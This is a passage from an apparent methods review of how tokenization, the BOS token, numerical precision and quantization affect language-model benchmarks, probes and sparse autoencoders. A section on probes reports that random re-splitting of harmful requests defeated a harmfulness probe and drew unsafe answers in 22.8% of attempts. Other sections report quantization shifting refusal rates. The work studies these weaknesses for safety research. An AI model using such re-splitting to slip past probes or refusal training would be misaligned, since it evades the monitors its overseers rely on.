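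A reasonable argument for tokenizing the space separately from the answer letter is that the scored token "D" then exactly matches the "D" in the prompt's list of options. The argument for joining them is that "Answer: D" normally ends in the single token "_D". A prompt that stops after the space splits that token, and the model has seldom had to continue from such a split. This second argument seems to explain the results better. If the exact match were important, adding a space before each letter in the list should increase the joined version's advantage, but for Llama 3.1 8B it reduced the advantage from 2.5 points to 1.4. The difference disappears when the options have numbers instead of letters, because Llama's tokenizer always separates a space from a digit.

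*Mind the Gap* recommends the joined space for all comparisons. If that is right, the choice is what Del Giudice and Gangestad call Type N, and the separate space should be left out of a multiverse meant to give the best estimate of a model's knowledge. Published studies use both, so a multiverse should include both if the aim is to find out how far published rankings depend on the analyst.

### Splitting the whole prompt differently

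In *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested much larger departures from the canonical tokenization than a lone space. They ran three chat models on 20 benchmarks, with the text split into its canonical tokens, into random finer tokens, and into single characters. Ghosh and Jyothi later ran a similar test on three models, across six tasks and 27 languages. The table gives the average share of its canonical score that each model lost.

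| Study | Model | Random tokenization | Single characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zheng and colleagues | Qwen 2.5 7B | 6.6% | 9.2% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 12.3% | 20.6% |
| | OLMo 2 7B | 26.9% | 38.0% |
| Ghosh and Jyothi | Qwen3 8B | 11.4% | 16.1% |
| | Llama 3.1 8B | 23.8% | 41.0% |
| | Gemma 3 12B | 9.9% | 20.9% |

Zheng and colleagues call the models surprisingly robust to non-canonical tokenization. That is fair for Qwen but less so for OLMo, which lost 49 points on one set of easy science questions when its input was split into single characters. Non-canonical tokens sometimes improved performance. Llama's tokenizer groups the digits of a long number from the left, so that 1000000 becomes 100 | 000 | 0. Grouping them from the right, as people do with commas, raised accuracy on ten-digit addition and subtraction from 36.5% to 70.2%.

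In *Word Recovery in Large Language Models Enables Character-Level Tokenization Robustness*, Yang, Yang and colleagues (2026) found that when a model reads text in pieces it almost never saw in training, it partly puts the words back together. They fed three models single characters and compared the activations in each layer with the model's vectors for whole tokens. At the best layer, between 51% and 97% of the canonical tokens were recognizable, depending on the model and the test. Removing the recovered tokens from the early layers cut accuracy sharply, so the models rely on them. Recovery does not explain why some models cope better than others, however. Qwen 2.5 7B recovered a smaller share than Llama 3.2 3B but lost only 2 to 9 points of accuracy, while Llama lost more than 30.

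Zheng and colleagues found that this robustness also depends on training. Base models given single characters produced mostly gibberish, and the robustness appeared when developers trained the models on requests and answers. Both the base and chat versions of Llama 3.1 8B could usually repeat an oddly split word correctly, but neither could reliably tell it from a misspelled one. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the base model continues the text in the same apparently misspelled style, whereas the chat model has learned to answer fluently however the request looks. An analyst who compares a chat model with its base model on non-canonically tokenized text would therefore see a difference that has little to do with the question under study.

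The multilingual results are worse partly because of the languages. Llama 3.1 8B is in both studies, and random tokenization hurts its performance roughly twice as much across the 27 languages as in the other study, although the benchmarks differ. Longer inputs are not the main reason, because accuracy still fell when Ghosh and Jyothi repeated one test with non-canonical tokenizations at most 5% longer than the canonical one. It fell from 66.9% to 62.5% in Hindi and from 78.9% to 71.1% in Hungarian, but barely changed in English (88.0% to 87.9%). Languages whose words the tokenizer already splits into many pieces tended to lose more, but Ghosh and Jyothi did not separate this from the amount of training text in each language, which may matter as much.

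The tokenizer itself can also affect results, but testing this requires training new models. In *TokSuite*, Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues (2025) released 14 models that are identical except for their tokenizers. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) reports on 123 models with 54 tokenizers. The less training text a language had, the more the models' ability to predict it varied with the tokenizer (a rank correlation of −0.52).

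*Mind the Gap* and *Broken Tokens?* seem to disagree, since one finds that a single space matters and the other finds that models are robust to thousands of odd splits. One reason is that in *Broken Tokens?*, Zheng and colleagues changed only the text the model read, and the model consistently wrote its answer in canonical tokens. The separate space in *Mind the Gap* requires the model to *produce* a non-canonical sequence, and models assign those very low probability. The other reason is that whether a model counts as robust depends on what the change in its score is compared with. Random tokenization lowered Qwen 2.5 7B's MMLU score by 3.7 points, which is small compared with its score of 71.7% but almost ten times the 0.4-point gap between the top two models in *Mind the Gap*.

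Averages can also hide a few large effects. In *Retokenization Reveals the Gap Between Semantics and Behavior*, Wolf, Kudriashov and Vaintrob (2026) split one token at a time, in 526 places across 20 sentences, and measured how each split changed the probability of a fixed continuation in the base version of OLMo 2 7B. The median split reduced the probability by about 10% and 39% of the splits increased it, but the worst split reduced it by a factor of more than 50.

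### Prompts that must line up

Tokenization causes a more practical problem for researchers who study a model's internals. One of their main tools is activation patching. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) describes running the model on a "clean" prompt and saving the activations, then running it on a "corrupted" prompt while overwriting some activations with the saved ones. If this restores the original behavior, the overwritten activations carried the information behind it. Patching from corrupted to clean shows which activations the behavior depends on.

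A well-studied example is indirect object identification, where the model must complete "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". A researcher might corrupt the prompt by replacing Mary with another name. If the tokenizer splits the new name in two, every later word moves one place to the right. The sixth token is "to" in the clean prompt but "went" in the corrupted one, so a patch at position six copies the activation of one word onto another.

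Studies usually avoid the problem by choosing tasks with single-token names or answers. *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms* (2025) defines its task with single-token names, and *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) gives the single-token answer as one reason for choosing its task. But BPE creates tokens for frequent strings, so single-token names are mostly those that are common in the tokenizer's training text. A circuit found with these names may not handle rarer names in the same way.

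With less tidy prompts, researchers have several options:

- **Drop the pairs that do not match.** *Spontaneous Context Restoration* (2026) excludes every pair with different token counts. It also limits patching to two of its four kinds of corruption, because the other two change the length.
- **Add padding tokens.** *From Reasoning to Answer* (2025) pads each segment to equal length, but warns that this can change the model's answer, and discards samples with a large difference in output scores after padding.
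- **Match by role.** *Position-aware Automatic Circuit Discovery* (2025) labels stretches of text, so that "Black Plague" in one example and "war" in another count as the same position. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) locates fixed section markers in both prompts and interpolates between them.
- **Add noise instead of swapping words.** *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) suggests this when no aligned replacement exists, but reports evidence that the corrupted run can then take the model outside its normal internal operation.

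Each option keeps different examples or changes the activations differently, so the options probably don't always identify the same components. A multiverse analysis could test this by running one circuit study with several of the options.

When a tokenizer splits a name, the researcher also has to choose which tokens to score. Suppose the candidates are Marta and Marcus, and the tokenizer splits both after "Mar". The first token cannot distinguish them because it is the same for both. Scoring the second token requires adding "Mar" to the input, so the model makes its prediction at a later position with part of the answer already given. Multiplying the two tokens' probabilities gives the probability of the whole name, but makes it harder to tell which position's activations produced it.

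*When Tokenization is Secretly Output Supervision* (2026) provides some evidence that tokenization affects what probes can read from a model. It studies small models trained on arithmetic problems with three-digit results, where some models write the result as one token and others write it digit by digit. At the equals sign, last-layer probes could read all three digits in the one-token models, but only the first digit to be written in the digit-by-digit models. A researcher who looked only at the equals sign in a digit-by-digit model might conclude that it had not worked out the answer, when it did not need the other digits yet. Because the models were trained differently, the experiment does not show what happens when an analyst re-tokenizes text for an already trained model.

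### What probes and features pick up

Wolf and colleagues measured how re-splitting affects probes. They trained two probes on the chat version of OLMo 2 7B using canonically tokenized text, one to separate harmful requests from harmless ones and the other to sort harmful requests into six topics. The first probe correctly classified every new harmful request in canonical tokens, but 60.3% after heavy random re-splitting, which left every character unchanged. The topic probe's accuracy fell from 76.2% to 57.1%, compared with 35% for always guessing the largest topic.

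The probes read the last token of the chat template, which comes after the request, so the drop did not come from reading a different word. A fault in the first probe cannot fully explain it either, because the model's behavior also changed. The model gave no unsafe responses with canonical tokens, but gave them in 22.8% of attempts with 21 to 40 extra tokens. The probe results come from a single model and 63 harmful requests, and they involve far more splitting than a stray space would cause.

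Wolf and colleagues read their probes at the final layer, and a probe in the middle of the model might have held up better. In *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models*, Jain, Day and Can (2026) split programming prompts into different tokens and measured how far the activation at the last token moved from its value under the standard tokenization. They repeated this at many stages of OLMo 2 7B's training. The shift shrank during training in most layers, though it didn't disappear, and it grew in the final layer.

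Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) have a different problem, which exists even with canonical text. They can reduce their error a great deal by memorizing common tokens, because an activation depends heavily on the last few tokens and some tokens are extremely frequent in the training text. In *Tokenized SAEs*, Dooms and Wilhelm (2025) estimate that 35% to 45% of the features in a public SAE for GPT-2 small mainly reconstruct common single tokens, and almost 70% mainly reconstruct common pairs of tokens. In one test, they gave the model each token alone, after a BOS token, and recorded which features became strongly active.

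Their remedy is to give the SAE a table with one learned vector per token. If *f* is the list of active features and *t* is the current token, the SAE reconstructs the activation as

*â* = *W*<sub>dec</sub> *f* + *b* + *W*<sub>lookup</sub>(*t*)

where *W*<sub>dec</sub> turns features back into an activation and *b* is a constant. The table supplies what the token alone predicts, and the features only have to account for the rest. With the table, under 5% of features responded strongly to any single token, and the SAE reached the same accuracy with about 25% fewer active features. In a blind rating of 20 features per SAE, the new features also seemed more complex, though Dooms and Wilhelm call that result preliminary. A small test on a larger model, Pythia 1.4B, also favored the table.

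A feature that a safety researcher labels "weapons" may really be a feature for the token "_weapon". If so, the researcher risks missing cases where it stays inactive because the tokenizer splits the word differently, such as after a typo or in another language. The GPT-2 results make this plausible, but Dooms and Wilhelm measured which tokens activate the features and did not test whether the features still activate when the same word is tokenized differently.

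## The beginning-of-sequence token

The BOS token is the same at the start of every text, so it carries no information about the text that follows. Leaving it out still ruins the predictions of some models, though it has almost no effect on those of others. A model's activations can change a great deal even when its predictions do not.

### What a head does when it finds nothing

Each layer of a model has many attention heads, which work in parallel. For token *i*, a head gives every token *j* up to that point a score *s<sub>ij</sub>* and turns the scores into weights:

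*α<sub>ij</sub>* = *e*<sup>*s<sub>ij</sub>*</sup> / Σ<sub>*m* ≤ *i*</sub> *e*<sup>*s<sub>im</sub>*</sup>

The weights are positive and sum to one. The head uses them to average the tokens' value vectors, which hold the information it passes on, and adds the result to the vector of token *i*. Since the weights can't all be zero, the head has no direct way to leave that vector unchanged.

Many attention heads perform a narrow function. *Why do LLMs attend to the first token?* (Barbero, Arroyo et al., 2025) describes one in Google's Gemma 7B that seems to respond only when the previous token is an apostrophe. Suppose such a head attends to ten tokens, including BOS, with no apostrophe among them, and each token scores 0. Each weight is then 0.1, and the head adds an average of ten irrelevant vectors. If BOS instead always scores 5, it gets *e*<sup>5</sup>/(*e*<sup>5</sup> + 9), or 94% of the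 attention, and if its value vector is close to zero, the head adds almost nothing. An apostrophe with a score of 10 would still get 99%. In the real head, BOS does have the smallest value vector, and the apostrophe has the largest.

Researchers call a position that attracts attention in this way an attention sink. In Llama 3.1 8B, 46% of the heads gave BOS more than 80% of their attention on average, compared with 78% of the heads in the 405B version. Barbero and colleagues argue that sinks are useful because they limit how much the tokens' vectors blend together over many layers. When they changed a single word in a Gemma 7B prompt, such as "greatest" to "best", the change spread much more strongly to other tokens if BOS was missing. Activation patching often relies on this kind of one-word change, so its results could also depend on whether BOS is present.

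### Massive activations

The sink usually has some extremely large activations. *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2024) calls these massive activations and defines them as single numbers above 100 and at least about 1,000 times the median. At one layer of Llama 2 7B, the largest was 2,622 and the median was 0.2. At most four of about 40,000 numbers were massive, always in the same two entries of the vector and only on the first token and the first period or line break.

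These numbers help create the sink. A layer rescales each token's vector to a standard size before its heads compute any scores. If two entries are enormous, rescaling shrinks all the others to nearly zero, so the heads receive almost the same vector for the token whatever the text is. Most heads then score this vector slightly above zero and ordinary tokens below zero.

Sun and colleagues tested whether the model needs the massive activations. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average prediction loss. A perplexity of 5 means the model is about as uncertain as if it were choosing among five equally likely tokens. Setting the massive activations to zero raised Llama 2 13B's perplexity from 4.88 to 5,729, but fixing them at their average value left it at 4.88. They concluded that the model uses these activations as constants and cannot work without them.

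That conclusion has not held for every model. In *A Refined Analysis of Massive Activations in LLMs*, Owen, Chowdhury and colleagues (2025) repeated the test on many more models and found that zeroing the massive activations barely affected some of them. Microsoft's Phi-4, for example, went from 6.08 to 6.23. OLMo 2 7B had no massive activations at all. They also point out that the 2024 experiments left out BOS by default, although developers usually intend their models to receive it.

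### Models that need BOS

Owen and colleagues therefore ran every model both ways. The table gives some of their perplexities on Wikipedia text.

| Model | With BOS | Without BOS |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | 6.40 | 311,000,000 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 8.05 | 57.14 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 6.38 | 122.60 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 6.88 | 8.47 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 5.49 | 14.35 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 7.26 | 7.28 |
| Mistral 7B | 4.99 | 5.00 |
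| OLMo 2 7B | 5.76 | 5.73 |
| Phi-4 | 6.08 | 6.06 |

Gemma 7B and the two Gemma 2 models had massive activations only when BOS was present. The Gemma 3 models had them with or without BOS, but the activations were much smaller without it. The loss of massive activations may not explain all of the damage from removing BOS. In Gemma 2 9B, zeroing them while keeping BOS raised perplexity only to 7.09, while removing BOS raised it to 122.60.

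The difference between models probably comes from training. Developers join many documents and cut the result into fixed-length sequences, so a training sequence can begin with an ordinary word from the middle of a document. Barbero and colleagues trained small models with 120 million weights to see how this affects the sink. They counted a head as having a sink if the first position received more than 30% of its attention on average.

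In a small model trained with BOS at the start of every sequence, 91% of heads had a sink on BOS. Removing BOS at test time cut that share to 0.05% and raised the loss from 2.69 to 7.56, or perplexity from about 15 to about 1,900. In a second model, trained without BOS, 65% of heads had a sink on whatever token came first, and adding BOS at test time made almost no difference. A third model was trained with BOS at the start of each document but not of every sequence. Removing it reduced the share of heads with a sink from 83% to 50% but barely changed the loss (2.67 to 2.68). The older Gemma models behave like the first small model, and Llama and Mistral behave more like the other two.

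### Token or position?

BOS normally comes first, so it is hard to tell whether the sink depends on the token or its position. In *It's Not RoPE that Creates Sinks*, Kiya, Ohashi and colleagues (2026) separated the two by swapping BOS with the 16th token of each text. They also ran the models without BOS. The table shows the percentage of heads with a sink at each position, using the same 30% threshold.

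| Model | Position 1, BOS first | Position 1, no BOS | Position 1, BOS moved | Position 16, BOS moved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 93.2 | 93.1 | 91.8 | 76.0 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 98.8 | 92.2 | 88.6 | 43.1 |
| Mistral 7B | 98.3 | 3.4 | 16.8 | 63.8 |

Attention sinks depend on both the position and the token, to different degrees in different models. The Llama models had a sink at the first position whatever token was there, and a second one at the BOS token when it was moved elsewhere. In Mistral, the sink mostly moved with the BOS token.

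Without BOS, the share of Mistral's heads with a sink at the first position fell from 98% to 3%, yet in Owen and colleagues' test the model predicted text just as well. An analyst who compared only predictions would therefore miss the large change in attention patterns. The sink has probably moved to other tokens. Sun and colleagues found massive activations in Mistral on punctuation and on words such as "and" and "of", and Owen and colleagues found that zeroing the massive activations still severely degraded the model when BOS was absent.

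Kiya and colleagues also investigated why the sink forms at the first position. Giving the first token another position's positional signal had little effect on the sink, so that signal isn't the main cause. A more likely cause is that the first token has nothing before it, so it can only attend to itself and its value vector is never mixed with any other. When they forced the 16th token to attend only to itself, a sink appeared there in 84% of Llama 2 7B's heads and 74% of Llama 3.2 3B's, but in only 15% of Mistral's. In texts that consisted of one repeated token, where mixing changes nothing because all the value vectors are identical, massive activations appeared at every position in Llama 3.2 3B. The repetition results were weaker and less consistent in two of the five models.

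Researchers also choose how to measure a sink. A threshold of 30% counts many more heads than one of 80%, and Kiya and colleagues warn that short texts inflate the count because each token divides its attention among fewer others.

### One token in ten, 99.9% of the total

The squared norm of a vector is the sum of its squared entries. Suppose a text has ten tokens. The BOS activation has a squared norm of 1,000,000 and the other nine have squared norms of 100 each, for a total of 1,000,900. An SAE that reconstructs BOS perfectly and returns zero for the other tokens captures 99.9% of the total while representing none of the text, whereas an SAE that reconstructs the other nine perfectly and returns zero for BOS captures 0.09%.

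A common score, the fraction of variance unexplained, divides the SAE's error by the error of always guessing the average activation, but it has the same problem. If the activations of the nine words are unrelated to BOS and average to zero, the useless SAE still leaves only 900/900,900, or 0.1%, of the variance unexplained.

BOS would also interfere with training. *Gemma Scope* (Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2024), a public collection of SAEs for Gemma 2, rescales the activations so that their average squared norm is 1, then minimizes the squared error plus a penalty *λ* for each active feature. If BOS is left out of the example, each word has a squared norm of 1 after rescaling. If BOS is included, the average before rescaling is 100,090, and each word's squared norm shrinks to about 0.001. If *λ* were 0.01, activating even one feature on a word would add about ten times more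 to the penalty than it could remove from the error, so the SAE would learn to activate no features on words.

Gemma Scope's developers therefore had good reason to exclude BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens from the training activations, and to mask them when averaging the scores. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a set of eight tests for SAEs, masks the same tokens in every test because some existing SAEs, including Gemma Scope's, were not trained on them. Without the mask, these SAEs would score lower because of positions they were never meant to handle. The problem is worse in tests that put an SAE's reconstruction back into the model, because a badly reconstructed BOS could disrupt every later token that attends to it.

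If an analyst masks BOS in the analysis instead of removing it from the input, the model still reads BOS and forms its usual sink, but the analyst ignores the activations at that position. Masking BOS also doesn't exclude every massive activation. Llama 2 7B also has them at the first period, and Owen and colleagues found them in Gemma 3 4B and 12B on ordinary words such as "polished" and "cold". If the input has no BOS, they may be on the first word, which a mask for special tokens doesn't cover. An analyst could instead drop every activation above a certain norm, but would have to choose the cutoff.

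The same arithmetic affects any analysis that averages over tokens. BOS can attend only to itself, so its activation is the same for every text. In the example, BOS has a norm of 1,000 and each word a norm of 10. In an average over ten tokens, BOS contributes a constant vector of norm 100, and the nine words together contribute a vector of norm at most 9. Two texts with nothing in common would then have a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means that the averages point in the same direction.

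Researchers make a steering vector by subtracting one average from another, which removes the constant part only if the texts are equally long. If each harmful request has 10 tokens and each harmless one has 20, the difference includes 1,000 × (1/10 − 1/20) = 50 units of the BOS direction. That is more than the words can contribute, so the vector would mostly encode length.

### What the software adds

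Analysts often leave the decision about BOS to their software. TransformerLens, a library for reading and editing a model's activations, adds BOS to every text by default, even for models that were trained without it. According to the comments in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/config/HookedTransformerConfig.py* (2026), attention heads often attend to the first position when no other token is relevant and lose information about the token there, so adding BOS seems to give better results in practice.

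According to the code in TransformerLens' *Coverage for transformer_lens/HookedTransformer.py* (2026), the library loads the tokenizers of OLMo, OLMo 2, Qwen3, Phi and one other family with automatic BOS switched off. It then checks whether the tokenizer adds BOS and, if not, adds the token separately. If a tokenizer has no BOS token, the library uses the end-of-sequence token instead. The library's newer interface, described in TransformerLens' *transformer_lens.model_bridge.bridge module*, keeps the same default.

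Other software follows the model's own tokenizer, and similar models can have different defaults. *Is there no BOS token?*, posted by viktoroo on Hugging Face, showed that Llama 3's tokenizer turns the word "test" into two tokens, BOS and the word, while the tokenizer of SmolLM2, a small model with a similar design, returns only the word. An analyst who ran the same script on both models would give BOS to only one of them.

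The TransformerLens default can also cause errors when an analyst tokenizes a prompt in pieces, because each piece gets its own BOS unless the analyst turns the setting off. If the analyst uses a piece only to count tokens, every position calculated from that count is off by one, and a patch meant for a name is applied to the neighboring token. If the analyst joins the pieces, the prompt has a BOS in the middle. Kiya and colleagues' experiment suggests that many heads would then form a sink there.

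### When leaving out BOS is a mistake

For the Gemma models in the table, leaving out BOS is a mistake. In Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms, this is a Type N decision, because omitting the token plainly measures the model worse. Gemma 7B can hardly predict text without BOS, so a low refusal rate would not be evidence about its safety training. A multiverse meant to measure these models should therefore always include BOS.

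For OLMo 2 and Phi-4, either including or omitting BOS is defensible in a study of behavior, since the models predict text equally well both ways. In a study of activations, including BOS is usually safer. Without it, the first word may become the attention sink, and if that word is the name or request under study, a probe would read a position dominated by massive activations. The choice is less clear for Llama and Mistral. Their tokenizers add BOS, so including it is the natural baseline. A run without it is a reasonable robustness test for behavior, but the two options are not interchangeable in a study of Mistral's attention.

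Measuring a new model's loss on ordinary text with and without BOS is a simple check that takes little compute. If the loss is much higher without BOS, omitting it is an error, but the activations may still have changed even if the loss is similar, as they did in Mistral. The text should be about as long as the prompts in the study. Many safety prompts are only a few dozen tokens long, but Owen and colleagues averaged the loss over 4,096 tokens for most models, so even a large loss on the first few tokens would barely have changed the average.

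The check matters most when the analyst compares two models. Suppose the chat template supplies BOS to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, while the base version receives text without it. The base model would have a perplexity of about 57 instead of 8, and the analyst could easily mistake the effect of the missing token for an effect of chat training.

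## Numerical precision and quantization

Two analysts can give the same model the same tokens, BOS included, and still get different results, because computers round numbers and don't always add them in the same order. Quantization is also a kind of rounding, but it changes the model's weights before the model runs, so it affects the results differently and needs a different remedy.

### How rounding changes an answer

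Analysts commonly run language models in a 16-bit format called BF16, which stores each number as a sign, a power of two and 7 further binary digits. FP16, the other common 16-bit format, has 10 of these digits and FP32 has 23. With only 7, BF16 can represent every second whole number between 256 and 512. The number 257 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the hardware settles such ties by choosing the neighbor whose last binary digit is zero, in this case 256. The order of addition therefore matters:

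(256 + 1) + 1 = 256 + 1 = 256

256 + (1 + 1) = 256 + 2 = 258

To calculate a single activation, a GPU may add thousands of products. It splits them into blocks, adds up the blocks in parallel and combines the subtotals. The split can depend on the type of GPU, the number of GPUs sharing the work, and the batch size, which is the number of requests processed together. *Stochastic CHAOS* (2026) points out that a routine can give identical results every time at one batch size but a different result at another. Willison (2025) quotes a report by Thinking Machines that names this dependence on batch size as the main reason hosted models answer the same request differently. Batch size varies with the load on the server, so one user's answer can depend on how many other people are using the model.

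GPUs keep the running total of most sums in FP32. Zhu, Thai and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Numerical Instability in LLM Inference*, inspected the machine instructions of the main routines and found that most of the error arises afterwards, when the GPU rounds each routine's result to 16 bits to store it. For example, if adding the same numbers in two different orders gives 256.9999 and 257.0001 in FP32, BF16 stores the first as 256 and the second as 258, so the difference grows from 0.0002 to 2.

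Most of these differences have no visible effect, but they can change which of two nearly tied tokens is chosen. *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) shows two BF16 runs on the same question. At one point the first run gave "know" a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91%, while the second gave "have" 46.65% and "know" 46.64%. Both runs used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable token, so the first wrote "know" and the second wrote "have". In a long answer, such a change may lead the model to try a different method and reach a different result.

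### One model on twelve setups

Yuan and colleagues measured how much this affects benchmark scores. They ran four models with greedy decoding on five mathematics and programming benchmarks, using every combination of two GPU types, two GPU counts (2 and 4) and three batch sizes (8, 16 and 32). Two were reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and could write up to 32,768 tokens. The other two were limited to 2,048. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy across the 12 setups, in percentage points, for AIME 2024 (30 competition problems) and MATH500 (500 problems).

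| Model | AIME, BF16 | AIME, FP16 | AIME, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

A standard deviation of 9.15 across twelve scores means the best and worst are at least 17 points apart. AIME magnifies the variation because each answer is worth 3.3 points, whereas on MATH500 many of the changes in individual answers cancel out.

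The length of the two reasoning models' answers to the same AIME problem also varied, with an average standard deviation of more than 9,000 tokens in BF16 and zero in FP32. Long answers have more chances for a near-tie, and Yuan and colleagues found that the top two tokens were often very close in reasoning models. On MATH500, more than 90% of the first model's answers diverged at some point in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32.

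Computing in FP32 is therefore an effective remedy, but they estimate that it doubles memory use and running time. Their alternative, LayerCast, stores the weights in 16 bits and converts each one to FP32 just before using it. With LayerCast, fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged, and memory use was 34% lower than with full FP32. LayerCast is still slow, though. When Zhu and colleagues used it to run Qwen3 14B on an H100 GPU, each token took 13 times as long as in BF16.

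Analysts can also sample tokens at random, run the model many times and report the average. For the first model on AIME, the standard deviation of the average score across six setups fell from 1.7 points with 16 runs to 0.4 with 64. Much of this variation probably came from random sampling, since the FP32 figures were 1.2 and 0.7, but Yuan and colleagues attribute most of it to numerical precision.

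Repeating a greedy run on the same machine with the same batch may only reproduce the same rounding errors, so the repetitions have to vary the setup. Varying the batch can still give false reassurance. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), it happens to make no difference at certain input sizes, so an analyst could measure zero variation by choosing a sequence length of 512 tokens.

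Scores in mathematics may be more fragile than refusals, because a model's first few words often determine whether it refuses. *A Paired Testing Protocol for Batch-Conditioned Refusal Robustness in LLM Serving* (2026) varied which requests shared a batch and found no overall effect on safety, though the test could only have detected an effect of about 4.7 points or more. The few answers that changed tended to become less safe.

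### Following the error through the layers

Zhu and colleagues traced how the error grows inside a model. Two runs' activations are no longer comparable once the runs have generated different tokens, so the researchers fed the low-precision runs the tokens from an FP32 reference run and compared the activations layer by layer. Each layer adds rounding error to the error it receives from the layer below, and attention brings in the errors stored for earlier tokens. The total squared error grew roughly exponentially with depth, and some layers contributed far more than others.

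To connect the error to the answers, they cut the stored numbers to anywhere from 3 to 22 binary digits and had the models answer 200 medical exam questions. Few answers changed while the error was small, but beyond a certain size many more did. Zhu and colleagues call this a threshold. They also tested several formats on 4,500 medical, legal and financial questions. These are the results for Qwen3 14B:

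| Method | Mean squared error after the last layer | Answers that differ from the FP32 reference |
|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 1.3 × 10<sup>−3</sup> | 8.03% |
| FP16 | 2.6 × 10<sup>−5</sup> | 3.84% |
| HEAL | 1.3 × 10<sup>−8</sup> | 0.07% |
| FP32 | 1.6 × 10<sup>−10</sup> | 0.01% |

HEAL, their own remedy, splits numbers into two 16-bit parts so that fast 16-bit hardware can compute with nearly FP32 precision. It takes about twice as long per token as BF16. The number of changed answers seems to fall gradually as numerical error shrinks, rather than suddenly at a threshold. FP16 has a fiftieth of BF16's error but still about half as many changed answers, perhaps because the gap between the two leading answers differs from question to question.

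Across the five models tested, switching from FP32 to BF16 changed between 8% and 17% of answers. Two BF16 runs might agree with each other more often. Accuracy did not shift systematically, and many of the changes came from questions where the model wavered between options. Rounding therefore matters less for an average over thousands of questions than for a claim about one answer, such as whether a model refused a particular request.

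### Quantization changes the model

The simplest form of quantization, round-to-nearest, rounds each weight to the nearest whole number of steps. With 4 bits, that number can be anything from −8 to 7. If the largest weight in a group is 0.7, the step is 0.7/7 = 0.1, so a weight of 0.26 becomes 0.3 and a weight of 0.04 becomes 0. Widely used methods such as GPTQ and AWQ choose the new values more carefully but, like round-to-nearest, set them before the model runs.

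Every run of the quantized model therefore contains the same changes. A thousand runs of a 4-bit model would give a precise estimate of how the 4-bit model behaves, but averaging them would not recover the original model's behavior. In the formula *μ* + *δ<sub>s</sub>* + *ε*, quantization belongs in *δ<sub>s</sub>*, while rounding noise belongs in *ε* when the runs vary the setup, along with other random variation such as the choice of prompts in circuit discovery.

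Zhu and colleagues separated the effect of computation precision from that of weight quantization by comparing 4-bit models with the same 4-bit weights run in FP32. Ordinary 16-bit computation changed 4.4% to 14.5% of the answers to 1,273 medical questions, and HEAL reduced this to at most 0.39%. HEAL made the quantized models' answers repeatable but did not undo the effects of quantization.

How quantization affects refusals depends on the model and the method. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) studies quantization of the KV cache, which stores the information that attention needs from earlier tokens, with the weights left unchanged. The table gives the share of 320 harmful prompts that each of three models refused.

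| Model | 16-bit | 8-bit cache | 4-bit cache | 3-bit cache | 2-bit cache |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek 7B | 51.9% | 50.6% | 49.7% | 32.8% | 16.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 65.3% | 64.4% | 65.0% | 76.6% | 34.7% |
| Mistral 7B | 35.6% | 33.8% | 33.4% | 32.2% | 18.4% |

At 3 bits, DeepSeek refused far fewer prompts than before and Llama refused more. Individual answers can also change while the total number of refusals barely changes. With a 4-bit cache, Mistral's refusals fell only from 114 to 107, but it complied with 23 prompts it had previously refused, so it must have refused 16 it had previously answered.

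The number of bits alone does not predict the effect of quantizing weights either. *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026) describes an audit in which some quantized versions changed refusal rates by up to 57 points, while no version in the 4-bit format Q4_K_M changed them by more than 3. The confidence intervals for all the 8-bit versions it covers include zero effect. *The Effect of Quantization on Clinical Benchmarks* (2026) found that five models in 16 bits refused between 10.2% and 74.9% of harmful medical requests. The gap between the highest and lowest rates was larger than any change due to quantization. A comparison between very different models might therefore still hold after quantization even if a claim that one model refuses 95% of harmful requests does not.

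BF16 and FP32 approximate the same computation, so the choice between them is Type E in Del Giudice and Gangestad's terms when the aim is to measure average behavior. Quantization is usually Type N. If a developer releases a 4-bit version, the evidence for its safety should come from that version, and pooling its results with the 16-bit model's would mix evidence about two different models. The two versions belong in one multiverse only if the claim covers every version that people are likely to use.

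### Features and neurons after quantization

Researchers usually train SAEs on full-precision models, but people may use quantized versions. In *Perplexity Can Miss SAE Feature Damage Under Quantization*, Duan (2026) tested whether the features carry over. For each of two models, Pythia-70M and Gemma 2 2B, Duan kept one public SAE fixed, rounded the model's weights to between 8 and 4 bits, and ran the original and quantized models on the same text.

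For each feature, Duan computed the correlation across tokens between its activations in the original and quantized models. A feature *survives* if the correlation is above 0.9, is *degraded* from 0.5 to 0.9, and is *damaged* below 0.5. Duan included only features that were active on more than 0.1% of tokens in the original model.

| Bits | Pythia, change in perplexity | Pythia, features surviving | Gemma, change in perplexity | Gemma, features surviving |
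|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | +1.0% | 98.3% | +2.6% | 99.1% |
| 7 | +2.3% | 86.3% | −5.6% | 81.3% |
| 6 | +14.7% | 62.4% | +4.0% | 51.3% |
| 5 | +71.2% | 38.0% | +17.7% | 27.7% |
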